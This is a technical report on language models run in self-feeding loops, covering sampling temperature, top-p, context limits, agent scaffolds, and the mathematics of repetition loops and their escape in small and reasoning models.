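# Language models in closed feedback loops: self-generated goals and coherence over time

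## How a language model runs on its own output

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Most people use these models in conversation, where the model replies and then stops until the person writes again. But the model doesn't require a person, because a few lines of code can feed its output back to it as the next input. The run then continues for as long as someone pays for the computing. Researchers study such runs to learn whether the text stays intelligible, what it settles into, and whether anything resembling a purpose appears in it.

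### One token at a time

Even a single ordinary reply comes out of a loop. The model reads the context, meaning all the text it conditions on at that step, and gives each possible next token a raw score, the logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the context, and the model then reads the longer context. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step as

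yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T),  sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

where sₙ is the context after n tokens, z(sₙ) the list of logits, yₙ₊₁ the new token and T the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the draw. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they are throughout. Whatever a run keeps of its own past therefore stands in the context and nowhere else.

Written out for a single token i, the probability is

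pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The tokens rank the same in every row, but their relative probabilities change with temperature. The leading token is 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1, and this limit is called greedy decoding. The difference between rows may not matter much for one draw, but it accumulates in a loop because the program feeds every draw back into the model. The weakest token is drawn about once in 63 draws at T = 0.5 and more than once in six at T = 2, and each time the rest of the text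 has to continue from it.

A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such weak candidates, and although each is very unlikely to be chosen, their combined probability is not negligible. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this tail of unlikely tokens for the gibberish they got by sampling freely from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year. They argued that free sampling draws too many unlikely tokens, which build up a context from which the model has difficulty returning to human-like text. Searching for the most probable text instead produced endless repetition.

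Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. The program finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. Suppose p = 0.9 in the example above, with temperature applied first. At T = 1 the two leading tokens reach 91.0%, so the program discards the third, and the remaining probabilities rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. At T = 2 the same two tokens reach only 81.4%, so the program keeps all three. A high temperature thus widens the set that top-p keeps, which matters when an experiment reports only one of the two settings. An older truncation rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of how the probabilities are distributed.

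Users cannot always set these numbers themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, says Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three. Anyone who wants to vary T over a long run may need a model with public weights. Farid used GPT-2 and the Pythia models, whose weights are also public, on a laptop.

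### Base models and chat models

The model in a feedback loop can be a base model or a chat model, and the two behave differently when no user is present. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into a chat model. Pre-training teaches a model to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The resulting base model only continues text, but placing sample conversations (fourteen, in one early recipe) before a question can make it act as a rudimentary assistant. Post-training then adjusts the weights on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate, which produces the chat models that most people know. According to Marks and colleagues, a chat model's reply is still a sampled continuation, now of a dialogue in which one character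 is a helpful assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

A base model left running continues its document. A chat model ends its turn by producing a special stop marker, after which the format requires a user message. To keep the model running, the program has to supply that message, using the model's own last reply, a second copy's reply, or a fixed line such as "continue". None of these is quite neutral, because a fixed "continue" is a small instruction that the model receives again every turn, and a model that receives its own words as a user's message may treat them as a request.

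A mismatch between pre-training and generation also affects both sorts. Farid notes that during pre-training the context comes from the training text, never from the model's own samples. When a model runs for a long time on its own output, the text can become less and less like anything it learned to continue.

### Three loops, and what each one keeps

The token-by-token loop keeps everything up to the limit of the context. One level up, a program waits until the model has finished a whole response and then calls it again with that response in the input. Call each such pass a cycle, and the surrounding program, with whatever memory, tools and instructions it supplies, a scaffold. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes this second loop as

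aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ)

where aₜ is the text after cycle t. The operator F has two parts: a template wraps the text in an instruction, for instance to rewrite what follows, and the model answers the result. In this design only the latest text survives. Nothing from cycle 3 reaches cycle 5 unless cycle 4 happened to repeat it. Other scaffolds hand back the whole transcript each time, and these sooner or later run out of room.

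The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much of its own output a loop can keep. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* lists limits of up to one million tokens for the company's newer models and up to 128,000 for a single response. Instructions, earlier messages and new output all count, so a loop that keeps everything could fill the window in about eight full-length responses. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, a problem developers call context rot.

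When a run reaches the context limit, the simplest outcome is that it stops. Some chat applications instead drop the oldest text first, so a self-feeding run may lose its opening instructions first unless the program protects them. The program can also ask the model for a summary and continue from that, which is called compaction. Losses are harder to see in this case. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the most recent turns word for word, and recommends a custom summarising prompt for cases where the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version in which the company returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward in fewer tokens. The person running the loop cannot read that item, so they cannot check whether it still contains a goal from the first hour.

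A model can also lose access to its earlier reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic, the system removes that reasoning from the history of older Claude models when a new user turn begins, but keeps it by default for more recent ones. If an older model stated a plan only in its reasoning, the plan would be gone by the next user turn.

Notes are the usual way to carry information from one context to the next. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a memory file holds notes that the model wrote to itself in earlier sessions, and the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into each new context, whichever comes first. An intention recorded past that limit is not loaded this way. What persists across cycles therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the scaffold's design, and the two are easy to confuse when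 a model appears to keep pursuing a goal.

In the slowest loop, developers train a model, or its successor, on text the model has produced. Farid treats generation as a fast clock and training as a slow one. Ordinarily, training only supplies the weights used for generation, but in self-training the generated text also drives the training. What carries over is then stored in the weights and persists even when the context is empty, whereas the token loop and the scaffold loop leave nothing behind once someone clears the context and deletes the notes. Repeated retraining of this sort can also degrade a model, an effect known as model collapse. Model collapse has little to do with what goes wrong inside a single long run, although popular accounts often conflate the two.

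### Closed loops, orbits and attractors

In this report, a run is a closed loop if the model's output becomes its next input and nothing new arrives from outside. It is an open loop if the model also takes in test results, tool output or a person's replies. Control engineers instead use "closed loop" for any system that corrects itself by feedback, and Farid calls training a closed loop in that sense.

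Someone still has to write the first text in a closed loop. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, for example, Jones (2026) started the runs by telling the model, in a system prompt, that it was talking with another AI and had "complete freedom". If a model speculates about freedom after that opening, the idea was already in its prompt.

The terms for describing how such loops behave come from dynamical systems, the study of rules applied repeatedly to a state. A fixed point of a rule F is a state x that F leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. A periodic orbit of period k is a set of k states that the rule visits in turn before returning to the first. An attractor is a state or pattern that runs from many starting points settle into and tend to stay in, and those starting points make up its basin of attraction. Repeatedly halving a number has one fixed point, zero, which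 attracts every starting number. Repeatedly flipping a number's sign sends 3 to −3 and back, an orbit of period two, but this orbit is not an attractor because a run that starts at 4 never gets closer to it. In a loop that rewrites a paragraph, a fixed point would be a paragraph that the model returns word for word.

Jones applies these terms exactly, but to a changed system. A fixed prompt is followed by a single slot, which holds a weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens, instead of one sampled token. The weights are the model's own next-token probabilities. This map has no random draws and no growing text, so one can compute its orbits. For a few orbits in a small Qwen model, Jones proves, using computer arithmetic with rigorous error bounds, that the orbit exists and attracts nearby states. Jones calls ordinary sampled generation with a growing context "a different system".

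In the ordinary system, the context grows with every token, so the full state never repeats. If a model writes "yes" forever, for example, the context with a hundred yeses is a different state from the one with ninety-nine, and the next-token probabilities can differ between them, even though the output looks like a fixed point. Farid concludes that statements about loops and attractors in sampled text are really about the recent tokens. Randomness makes these terms even less exact, because at temperatures above zero a run can leave any pattern unless a truncation rule has removed every alternative.

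With greedy decoding and a context window of fixed length, a model's output must in principle eventually start repeating exactly, because the window can hold only finitely many contexts and the same context always produces the same next token. This is no help in practice because the number of possible contexts is so large. The Qwen model that Jones studied has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so even a two-token window has 23 billion possible contents.

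Tacheny takes the other way out and redefines the terms by measurement. The classical theorems need conditions on F that nobody can verify for a prompted language model, and the states are texts, which one can compare only indirectly, by turning each into a vector that stands for its meaning. Tacheny then looks for a cluster: an unbroken stretch of cycles in which each text resembles the one before it above a set threshold and all of them stay near a common centre, with a few lapses allowed. The centre is the attractor. A run is contractive if it ends up inside one cluster for good, oscillatory if it moves among several in recurring fashion, and exploratory if it never settles. (No oscillatory run appeared in Tacheny's experiments.)

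This definition is workable but weaker than the textbook one. Whether a run "has an attractor" depends on the thresholds and on how long the run was observed. A text that stays near one theme for fifty cycles will count, even if it would have moved away from that theme by the five-hundredth. Tacheny acknowledges this and makes no claim about the infinite limit.

### From recursive prompts to agent loops

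Programs that prompt themselves became popular in the spring of 2023. The simplest were recursive prompts, which instructed a model to print the same prompt with its numbers advanced by one step, so that each output was a complete new input. One of them generated the Fibonacci sequence. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March, added web browsing and files. Inquirer Technology's *How AutoGPT Lets AI Do Everything For You* (2023) quoted the claim that it could "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, repeatedly created tasks, carried them out and reordered the list, using a database of earlier results as memory. Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* notes that it also began from an objective the user provided. By 2026 such loops had become ordinary tools for programmers. *The Coming Loop* (2026), an essay on coding agents, opens with a remark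 by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "My job is to write loops." The essay describes one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model calls tools and reads the results until it declares itself done. An outer program then decides whether to stop or to keep going by continuing the session, injecting a message or starting afresh with an altered context.

Nearly all of these runs are open loops, in which the model keeps receiving outside information such as test results and file contents, and nearly all start from a goal that a human set. They show that a model can work for a long time without further prompting, but much less about what it would do with no task. Evidence on that has to come from the rarer runs in which researchers withheld the goal.

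The first question about any loop left running is whether the model develops goals that the prompt did not name, and both states them and acts on them. The second is whether those goals last through hundreds of cycles and through the summaries that replace the early text. The third is whether the text stays coherent, meaning intelligible, consistent with itself and on topic. The answers can differ within one run. For example, a model can tell a clear story for hours without pursuing any goal, or a scaffold can preserve a goal in a notes file long after the text around it has stopped making sense.

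## Why the text falls into repetition

In the simplest and best-understood failure, a model repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and counted how many ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages did, compared with 0.28% of human-written ones.

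A language model is unlikely to have learned to repeat itself by directly imitating human text, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeat the sentence before them.

### Each copy makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that the probability of a phrase rises every time it recurs in the context. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Xu and colleagues then measured the effect using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They fed each one, repeated a hundred times in a row, to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

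Xu and colleagues give the example "I love oranges". Many words could follow "I love", but if the context already contains "I love oranges", the model has an earlier case to copy, and "oranges" becomes more likely. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies kept raising it, with few interruptions, until it reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect and found it stronger for sentences that started with a high probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it tends to produce the sentences that reinforce themselves fastest.

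Copying from the context is usually useful. A name that appears in the first paragraph of an article will probably appear again, and a model that could not reuse it would write badly. But copying a whole sentence can lead to repetition, because each copy adds to the evidence for copying it again.

Larger models show the same effect. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten copies of a sentence significantly raised its probability in every model tested, including LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, and that even one repeated token can start the process. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurement to 200 copies in eleven instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The odds of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 copies, the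 odds for a typical token were about 400 to one in Llama 3.2 3B and about 66 million to one in Gemma 2 9B.

Speech models also fall into repetition. In a test described in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), the more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into a context that had not contained it, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In one system, the word that came to dominate a repetitive stretch was already becoming more frequent before the stretch began.

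Researchers agree less about where the tendency comes from. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between looping and repetition in the training data. Looping fell sharply when they selectively dropped attention to repeated words during training. This explanation of how a model acquires the tendency is compatible with self-reinforcement, which describes what the tendency does during generation. It is also consistent with the 0.02% figure, because training text can contain many repeated words and phrases even though whole sentences almost never repeat.

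### The chance of leaving

Farid starts from the fact that as long as every sampled token is the next token in the repetition loop, the context is fixed in advance, and so are the logits. One greedy run is therefore enough to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature.

Call one trip through the repeated block a round, to keep it apart from a cycle, which is a complete response. At every token in the round, the loop's token competes with the rest of the vocabulary. Each rival lies some distance below it in logits, and the probability of staying on the loop at that token is

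stay = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap/T)),

where the sum runs over all rivals. To remain in the loop for a whole round, the run has to stay at every token, so the chance of leaving is one minus the product of these probabilities. At low temperature the closest rival dominates the sum, and the result shrinks to

chance of leaving in one round ≈ m · exp(−gap/T).

Here the gap is the smallest logit gap anywhere in the round, and m is the number of exits that share it. This form is known in chemistry and physics as the Arrhenius law. It also gives the rate at which heat drives a particle out of a well, with the height of the barrier in place of the gap.

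In a loop with a single exit at T = 0.5, a gap of 0.36 gives exp(−0.72) = 0.487, so the chance of leaving in each round is 0.487/1.487, or about 33%. The short formula gives 49%, which is too high because the formula holds only when the gap is large compared with the temperature. With a gap of 3.6, exp(−7.2) is 0.00075 and the chance falls to about 0.07%, which raises the average wait from three rounds to more than 1,300. Raising the temperature to 1 would shorten the second wait to about 38 rounds.

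Both gaps are close to ones that Farid measured. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M each continued 40 short, neutral sentence openings, writing 320 tokens per opening by greedy decoding. Each model ended in a loop on 37 of the 40 prompts. One of GPT-2's loops was the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power." GPT-2's median loop was 23 tokens long. The median gap in GPT-2 rose from 0.36 in the second round to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, by which time it had nearly levelled off. The median gap in Pythia-160M rose from 0.47 to 1.83 and then to 2.77 by the tenth round.

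The later medians come from fewer loops, since only blocks of 16 tokens or fewer fit twenty times into 320 tokens. But the growth is hardly in doubt, because the gap widened between the second and sixth rounds in all 36 GPT-2 loops that lasted long enough to compare, and in 35 of 37 Pythia-160M loops.

Farid also tested the escape law by working backwards, estimating the gap from how the chance of leaving changed with temperature. The estimates differed from the measured gap by a median of 6.9% in GPT-2 and 5.7% in Pythia-160M, and simulated sampling agreed with the calculated chances. This agreement is unsurprising because the law follows almost directly from the softmax formula. However, the rate at which the gap grows could not have been deduced from the formula.

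### Whether a loop can hold for good

The probability that a run never leaves is greater than zero only if its chances of leaving, summed over all future rounds, add up to a finite total. Farid works this out for three ways the gap might grow.

If the logit advantage of repeating over leaving the loop grows by a fixed amount b with every round, the chance of leaving is multiplied by exp(−b/T) each time, where T is the sampling temperature. These chances shrink geometrically, so their sum over all rounds is finite at every temperature, and a run always has some probability of never leaving the loop.

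If the gap grows as γ · ln c in round c, the chance of leaving in that round falls as c to the power −γ/T. When T is at least γ, these chances add up to infinity over all rounds, and every run eventually escapes. When T is below γ, their sum is finite, and a run can be stuck forever. With γ = 1, for example, the chance falls as 1/√c at T = 2, so escape is certain, but as 1/c² at T = 0.5, so it is not.

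If the gap instead levels off, the chance of leaving the loop at each step settles at a fixed value above zero. The text is then certain to leave the loop eventually at any temperature, though the average wait grows as exp(gap/T).

| How the gap grows | Can it trap a run for good? | Best fit in GPT-2 | Best fit in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Yes, at every temperature | 7 of 36 loops | 5 of 37 loops |
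| Logarithmically | Yes, below T = γ | 8 of 36 | 6 of 37 |
| Levelling off | No | 21 of 36 | 26 of 37 |

The counts alone would be moderate evidence, since 15 of the GPT-2 loops fitted another law better and a run of 320 tokens leaves few rounds for telling the curves apart. Farid also observed that the internal state from which GPT-2 computes its logits returned closer and closer to its value one round before. The relative distance fell from 0.51 in the first round to 0.013 in the twelfth. This strengthens the evidence because the logits must stop changing once that state does.

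Chen and Wang saw a slow rise over 200 copies, but this does not contradict the result above, because they tracked the typical token and a run usually breaks out of the repetition at the least probable one. The rise is still a reason to be careful about assuming that the gap levels off as early in larger models.

With a levelled-off gap, no run is stuck forever under plain temperature sampling, and the practical question becomes how long the run goes on. A loop has an even chance of lasting N rounds when the chance of leaving in each is about ln 2 / N. Putting the escape law into that condition and solving for temperature gives

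T ≈ gap / ln(mN / ln 2).

With a gap of 3.6 and one exit, a run of 16 rounds has an even chance of escape at a temperature of about 1.15. The temperature required drops to 0.49 for a run of 1,000 rounds and 0.25 for a run of a million. A longer run can escape at a lower temperature because it has more draws, and an unlikely token needs to come up only once. The required temperature falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the run's length.

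At every token in a real loop, many possible next tokens would break the repetition, so the model escapes at lower temperatures than this example suggests. The median temperature at which GPT-2 had an even chance of leaving a loop was 0.67 within a single round and 0.40 within 1,024 rounds. Farid calculated the second figure by assuming that the last recorded round of each run kept repeating. One GPT-2 run sampled at T = 0.55 entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens, and left both.

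Larger models had deeper traps. In four Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, the gap settled at a median of 3.0 at 70 million parameters, 3.6 at 160 million, 4.5 at 410 million and 4.8 at 1 billion. The temperature needed for an even chance of escape within 16 rounds rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Raising the temperature can compensate only so far, because the text becomes incoherent if it goes much higher.

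### How top-p closes the exit

Without truncation, the program can draw any token, however unlikely. With top-p sampling, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least p, the program discards all the others, so the draw is no longer random. Chen and Wang proved that for any p above one half, a token locks exactly when its probability reaches p, and that temperature sampling without truncation never locks.

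In the example above, at T = 0.5 and a gap of 3.6, the loop's token has a probability of 99.93%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the remaining 0.07%, so the model can't leave the loop at that token. At a gap of 0.36, the loop's token has a probability of only 67%, so top-p keeps its rival. With a single rival, top-p starts removing it at a gap of T · ln(p/(1−p)), which is 1.1 here. GPT-2's median gap passed that value between the second and sixth rounds. With a full vocabulary, the gap must be larger because other tokens also take some of the probability. The model is locked into the loop only when top-p removes the alternatives to every token in the repeated block.

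A temperature below 1 can make this worse in programs that apply it before truncation, because it raises the leading token's share. At T = 0.7 and p = 0.9, a token then locks once the model's original probability for it reaches 82.3%. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, truncates first by default, so temperature doesn't affect when a token locks.

To see how often this happens, Chen and Wang pasted up to 200 copies of each of a set of sentences and short structured texts into the contexts of their eleven models. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies. Without truncation, none were. Top-p was meant partly to prevent repetition, and it did so in GPT-2 Large, where Holtzman and colleagues found that only 0.36% of passages sampled at p = 0.95 ended in a loop. It seems to prevent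 most loops from starting, but also to keep the text from leaving a loop once one has started.

The 71% to 100% range doesn't measure how often a model begins a loop, because the researchers inserted the copies themselves. When Chen and Wang let models write freely with their developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B never looped on requests for prose, and Llama 3.1 8B looped on 7% of them. On requests for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON, Qwen looped on 21% and Llama on 16%.

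Most of the looping also persisted when exact locks were impossible. At T = 0.6 without truncation, where nothing can lock, Qwen3-4B still looped until the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 structured texts, compared with 59 under its default settings. For Llama 3.1 8B the numbers were 40 and 54. Over 3,000 tokens, a 0.07% chance per round of leaving the loop is nearly the same as no chance. Over a run that lasts weeks, a model with that small chance will almost certainly leave the loop at some point, but it never can if truncation has removed the chance entirely.

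### Why reasoning models loop

Looping had become a minor problem in many chat models, but it returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1's distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

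Distilled models learn from text written by a stronger model, the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping, and they describe two ways such errors produce loops.

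One proposed cause of repetition is called risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text continues with the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. Suppose also that the model has not learned to distinguish the correct step from n − 1 wrong ones. Training loss is then lowest when the model spreads the probability 1 − p evenly over the n candidate steps, giving each (1 − p)/n. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its full probability p. When n is large enough, restating becomes the most likely single move, and greedy decoding chooses it every time.

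Pipis and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with small models trained from scratch. A path leads from a start to a fork with five branches, only one of which reaches the goal. The training examples moved forward with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot identify the right branch gives each one a probability of about 0.14, so going back becomes the most likely move. Under greedy decoding, the trained model moved back and forth between the start and the fork before taking a more or less arbitrary branch. In a version whose examples also occasionally tried wrong branches, sampling at T = 1 reduced this repetition, but the walks still averaged 105.5 steps, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap because it gets the model out of the loop without teaching it which branch to take.

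The other cause, a small but persistent bias in the model's probabilities, can produce repetition even without a hard step. A model trained to choose among all five branches of a fork with equal probability learned the proportions with small errors, and the errors persisted. On 96.7% of consecutive visits to the fork, the same branch had the highest probability. Such a bias has little effect when the model samples, but under greedy decoding it makes the model take the same dead-end branch repeatedly.

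Similar loops appear in real traces. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a divisibility problem, ran into a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake, several times in a row. The comparison with the toy problem is suggestive, but a few traces are not enough to tell how much of the looping in real models each cause explains.

In a more direct test, Pipis and colleagues cut off another of the student's traces where the final loop begins and had both models continue from there. The student fell back into a loop in all five attempts and the teacher in none. At T = 0.7, they sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check for an idea that would advance the solution. It found such an idea in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. Because both models continued the same text, the difference must come from their weights.

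Self-reinforcement still plays a part after a loop starts. The next-token probabilities look fairly normal at first, then become more lopsided as the text repeats. This suggests that learning errors explain much of why a reasoning model enters a loop, while self-reinforcement keeps it there.

### Going round without repeating the words

Many reasoning traces get stuck well before they repeat anything exactly. On a problem about pairing letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote paragraph after paragraph rewording the same point, that the two letters of a pair are in alphabetical order, before the trace fell into exact repetition.

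In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of a looping trace into 200 groups according to the model's internal state, so that sentences with similar meanings landed together. The trace was already circling through the same few groups before its wording repeated. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which open a fresh attempt, became unusually frequent just before the text began repeating word for word. Once the repetition began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

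A model can repeat itself without falling into an exact loop. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At T = 0.2 the model kept repeating the same step in slightly different words. 13 of the 18 traces reached the limit, and none contained an exact loop.

The escape law does not cover such cases because it counts any departure from the expected token as an exit. That is correct when the loop is a fixed string, but in a trace that keeps rechecking one step, dozens of different tokens may lead back to the same thought. The wording can change in every sentence while the run makes no progress. Software that looks for repeated strings can also miss this, so a low loop count does not show that a run is progressing.

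Duan and colleagues also built a test set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, from long division to logical paradoxes. Loops of whole statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had them on 44.86% of the problems, while no ordinary instruction-tuned model exceeded 3%. Loops of digits occurred in every kind of model, some even at T = 1. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7% of the set, almost always in digits. Neither looped on any of the 2025 AIME problems.

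The effect of model size on looping is less clear than the AIME results suggest. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between the two across all their models. In their figures, the looping rate of the distilled Qwen models falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while that of the Qwen3 models stays near 30% from 8 to 32 billion. A lower looping rate also does not mean that loops are easier to leave. The Pythia models looped on 33 to 37 of 40 prompts at every size, but their loops became harder to leave as the models grew.

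Farid measured those traps only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The formula should hold for any model sampled by temperature alone, because it comes from the softmax. But the gaps and the temperatures needed to escape could be quite different in the far larger models that people now leave running. Farid lists as open questions whether the gap keeps growing with model size and whether rethinking without exact repetition has its own escape law.

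## What sampling temperature does to a long run

Raising the temperature helps a run leave a repetition loop, but it also makes unlikely tokens more likely, including ones that make no sense in context. In a long run with a small model, only a narrow range of temperatures avoids both repetition loops and nonsense.

### The range that gives coherent text

Farid looked for temperatures that avoid both repetition and incoherence by generating text with GPT-2 and Pythia-160M at twelve temperatures, with three 200-token samples for each of 40 prompts. Farid compared these samples with human continuations of 200 web passages. A sample counted as repetitive if its share of repeated four-token sequences was higher than that of 95% of the human texts. It counted as incoherent if its tokens had a lower average log-probability under a separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, than those of 90% of the human texts.

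Both models wrote coherent text most often at T = 0.8, GPT-2 in 82% of its samples and Pythia-160M in 71%. At 0.6 and 0.9, fewer than 25% of either model's samples were coherent. At T = 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's samples and 74% of Pythia-160M's ended in an exact loop. That share was at most 6% at T = 0.7 and zero from 0.9 upwards. Other samples were repetitive without looping exactly. Together, looping and repetitive samples fell below half at about T = 0.67 for GPT-2 and 0.72 for Pythia-160M. Incoherent samples rose above half at 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.86 for Pythia-160M.

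A score of 82% is close to the human level, because up to 15% of the human texts would fail at least one of the two tests, so human writing might score only 85%. But the tests measure repetition and surprise, and fluent nonsense could pass both. The peak score also doesn't show how much the prompts differed. A typical prompt gave coherent text at only two of the twelve temperatures, and two prompts in GPT-2 and five in Pythia-160M didn't give coherent text at any temperature. Larger Pythia models gave coherent text over a wider range of temperatures.

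Companies that release reasoning models recommend a similarly limited range. DeepSeek-R1's documentation, as Farid notes, recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid both failures, and Qwen3's recommends 0.6. In the test of Qwen3-0.6B described earlier, the model reached the answer on 5 of the 18 problems at T = 0.2, 10 at 0.4, 11 at 0.6, and 4 at both 1.0 and 1.3. At the low end, it failed mainly by rewording itself endlessly. The results fit a range centred on the recommended value, but 18 problems are too few to locate its edges. The difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could well be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the evidence for a drop between 0.6 and 1.0 is only somewhat stronger (p = 0.04).

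### Whether the change is a phase transition

To a physicist, the switch from repetition to gibberish looks like a phase transition, a sudden change in the behaviour of a large system, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated past a critical temperature. The comparison matters for long runs because a true phase transition is defined for infinitely long text. Below the critical temperature, order persists at any distance, and above it, order dies out. A crossover is a gradual change, with no critical temperature separating the two behaviours.

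Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, looked for the transition in Pythia-160M. They gave the model only a start marker and sampled without truncation. They then replaced each word with its part of speech, because 18 tags are easier to count than tens of thousands of words. Finally, they measured how strongly the tag at one position depends on the tag at a distant one.

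At T = 0.4, the correlation between proper nouns fell with distance but levelled off above zero, as expected in repetitive text. At T = 1.6, it faded quickly. At T = 1, it followed a power law with exponent −0.2, so doubling the distance removes only 13% of the correlation, and a thousandfold increase still leaves a quarter of it. Human writing also shows power laws of this kind.

To find where the behaviour changes, Nakaishi and colleagues added up the correlations over all pairs of positions and divided the sum by the length of the text. A simpler way to calculate this quantity, the integrated correlation, is to measure the share of proper nouns in each of many texts of N tags and multiply the variance of those shares by N. If distant words are independent, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the texts get longer, so the product levels off.

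If each text is stuck repeating its own pattern, the tag shares continue to differ between texts, however long the texts get. Suppose half the texts repeat a sentence in which 40% of the tags are proper nouns, and the other half repeat a sentence with none. The variance of the proper-noun share between texts is 0.04 at any length, so the integrated correlation grows with length, from about 10 for texts of 256 tags to about 41 for texts of 1,024.

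In Pythia-160M, the integrated correlation grew in proportion to text length at temperatures below about T = 1, but levelled off with length at higher temperatures. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did small models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. This change with temperature was absent at the start of training and appeared after about a hundred steps, so the model learns it from language rather than getting it from the softmax alone.

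Nakaishi and colleagues conjecture that natural language itself lies on the border between repetition and gibberish. At T = 1 a model samples from exactly the probabilities it learned, so if the border is at T = 1, the language it learned would lie there too. They add that the model predicts real text best at T = 1. This is weak support, because training optimizes the model's predictions of real text at that temperature, so we would expect it to do best there with or without a phase transition.

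The change occurs at roughly the same temperature in other models and with other measures. In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*, converted the words into vectors that represent their meanings, and measured how similar the vectors were as the distance between words increased. At T = 0.1, Qwen repeated a list about devouring a man, a whale and a ship. The periodic pattern disappeared at about T = 0.8 in both models, though this figure is approximate because Mikhaylovskiy tested no temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

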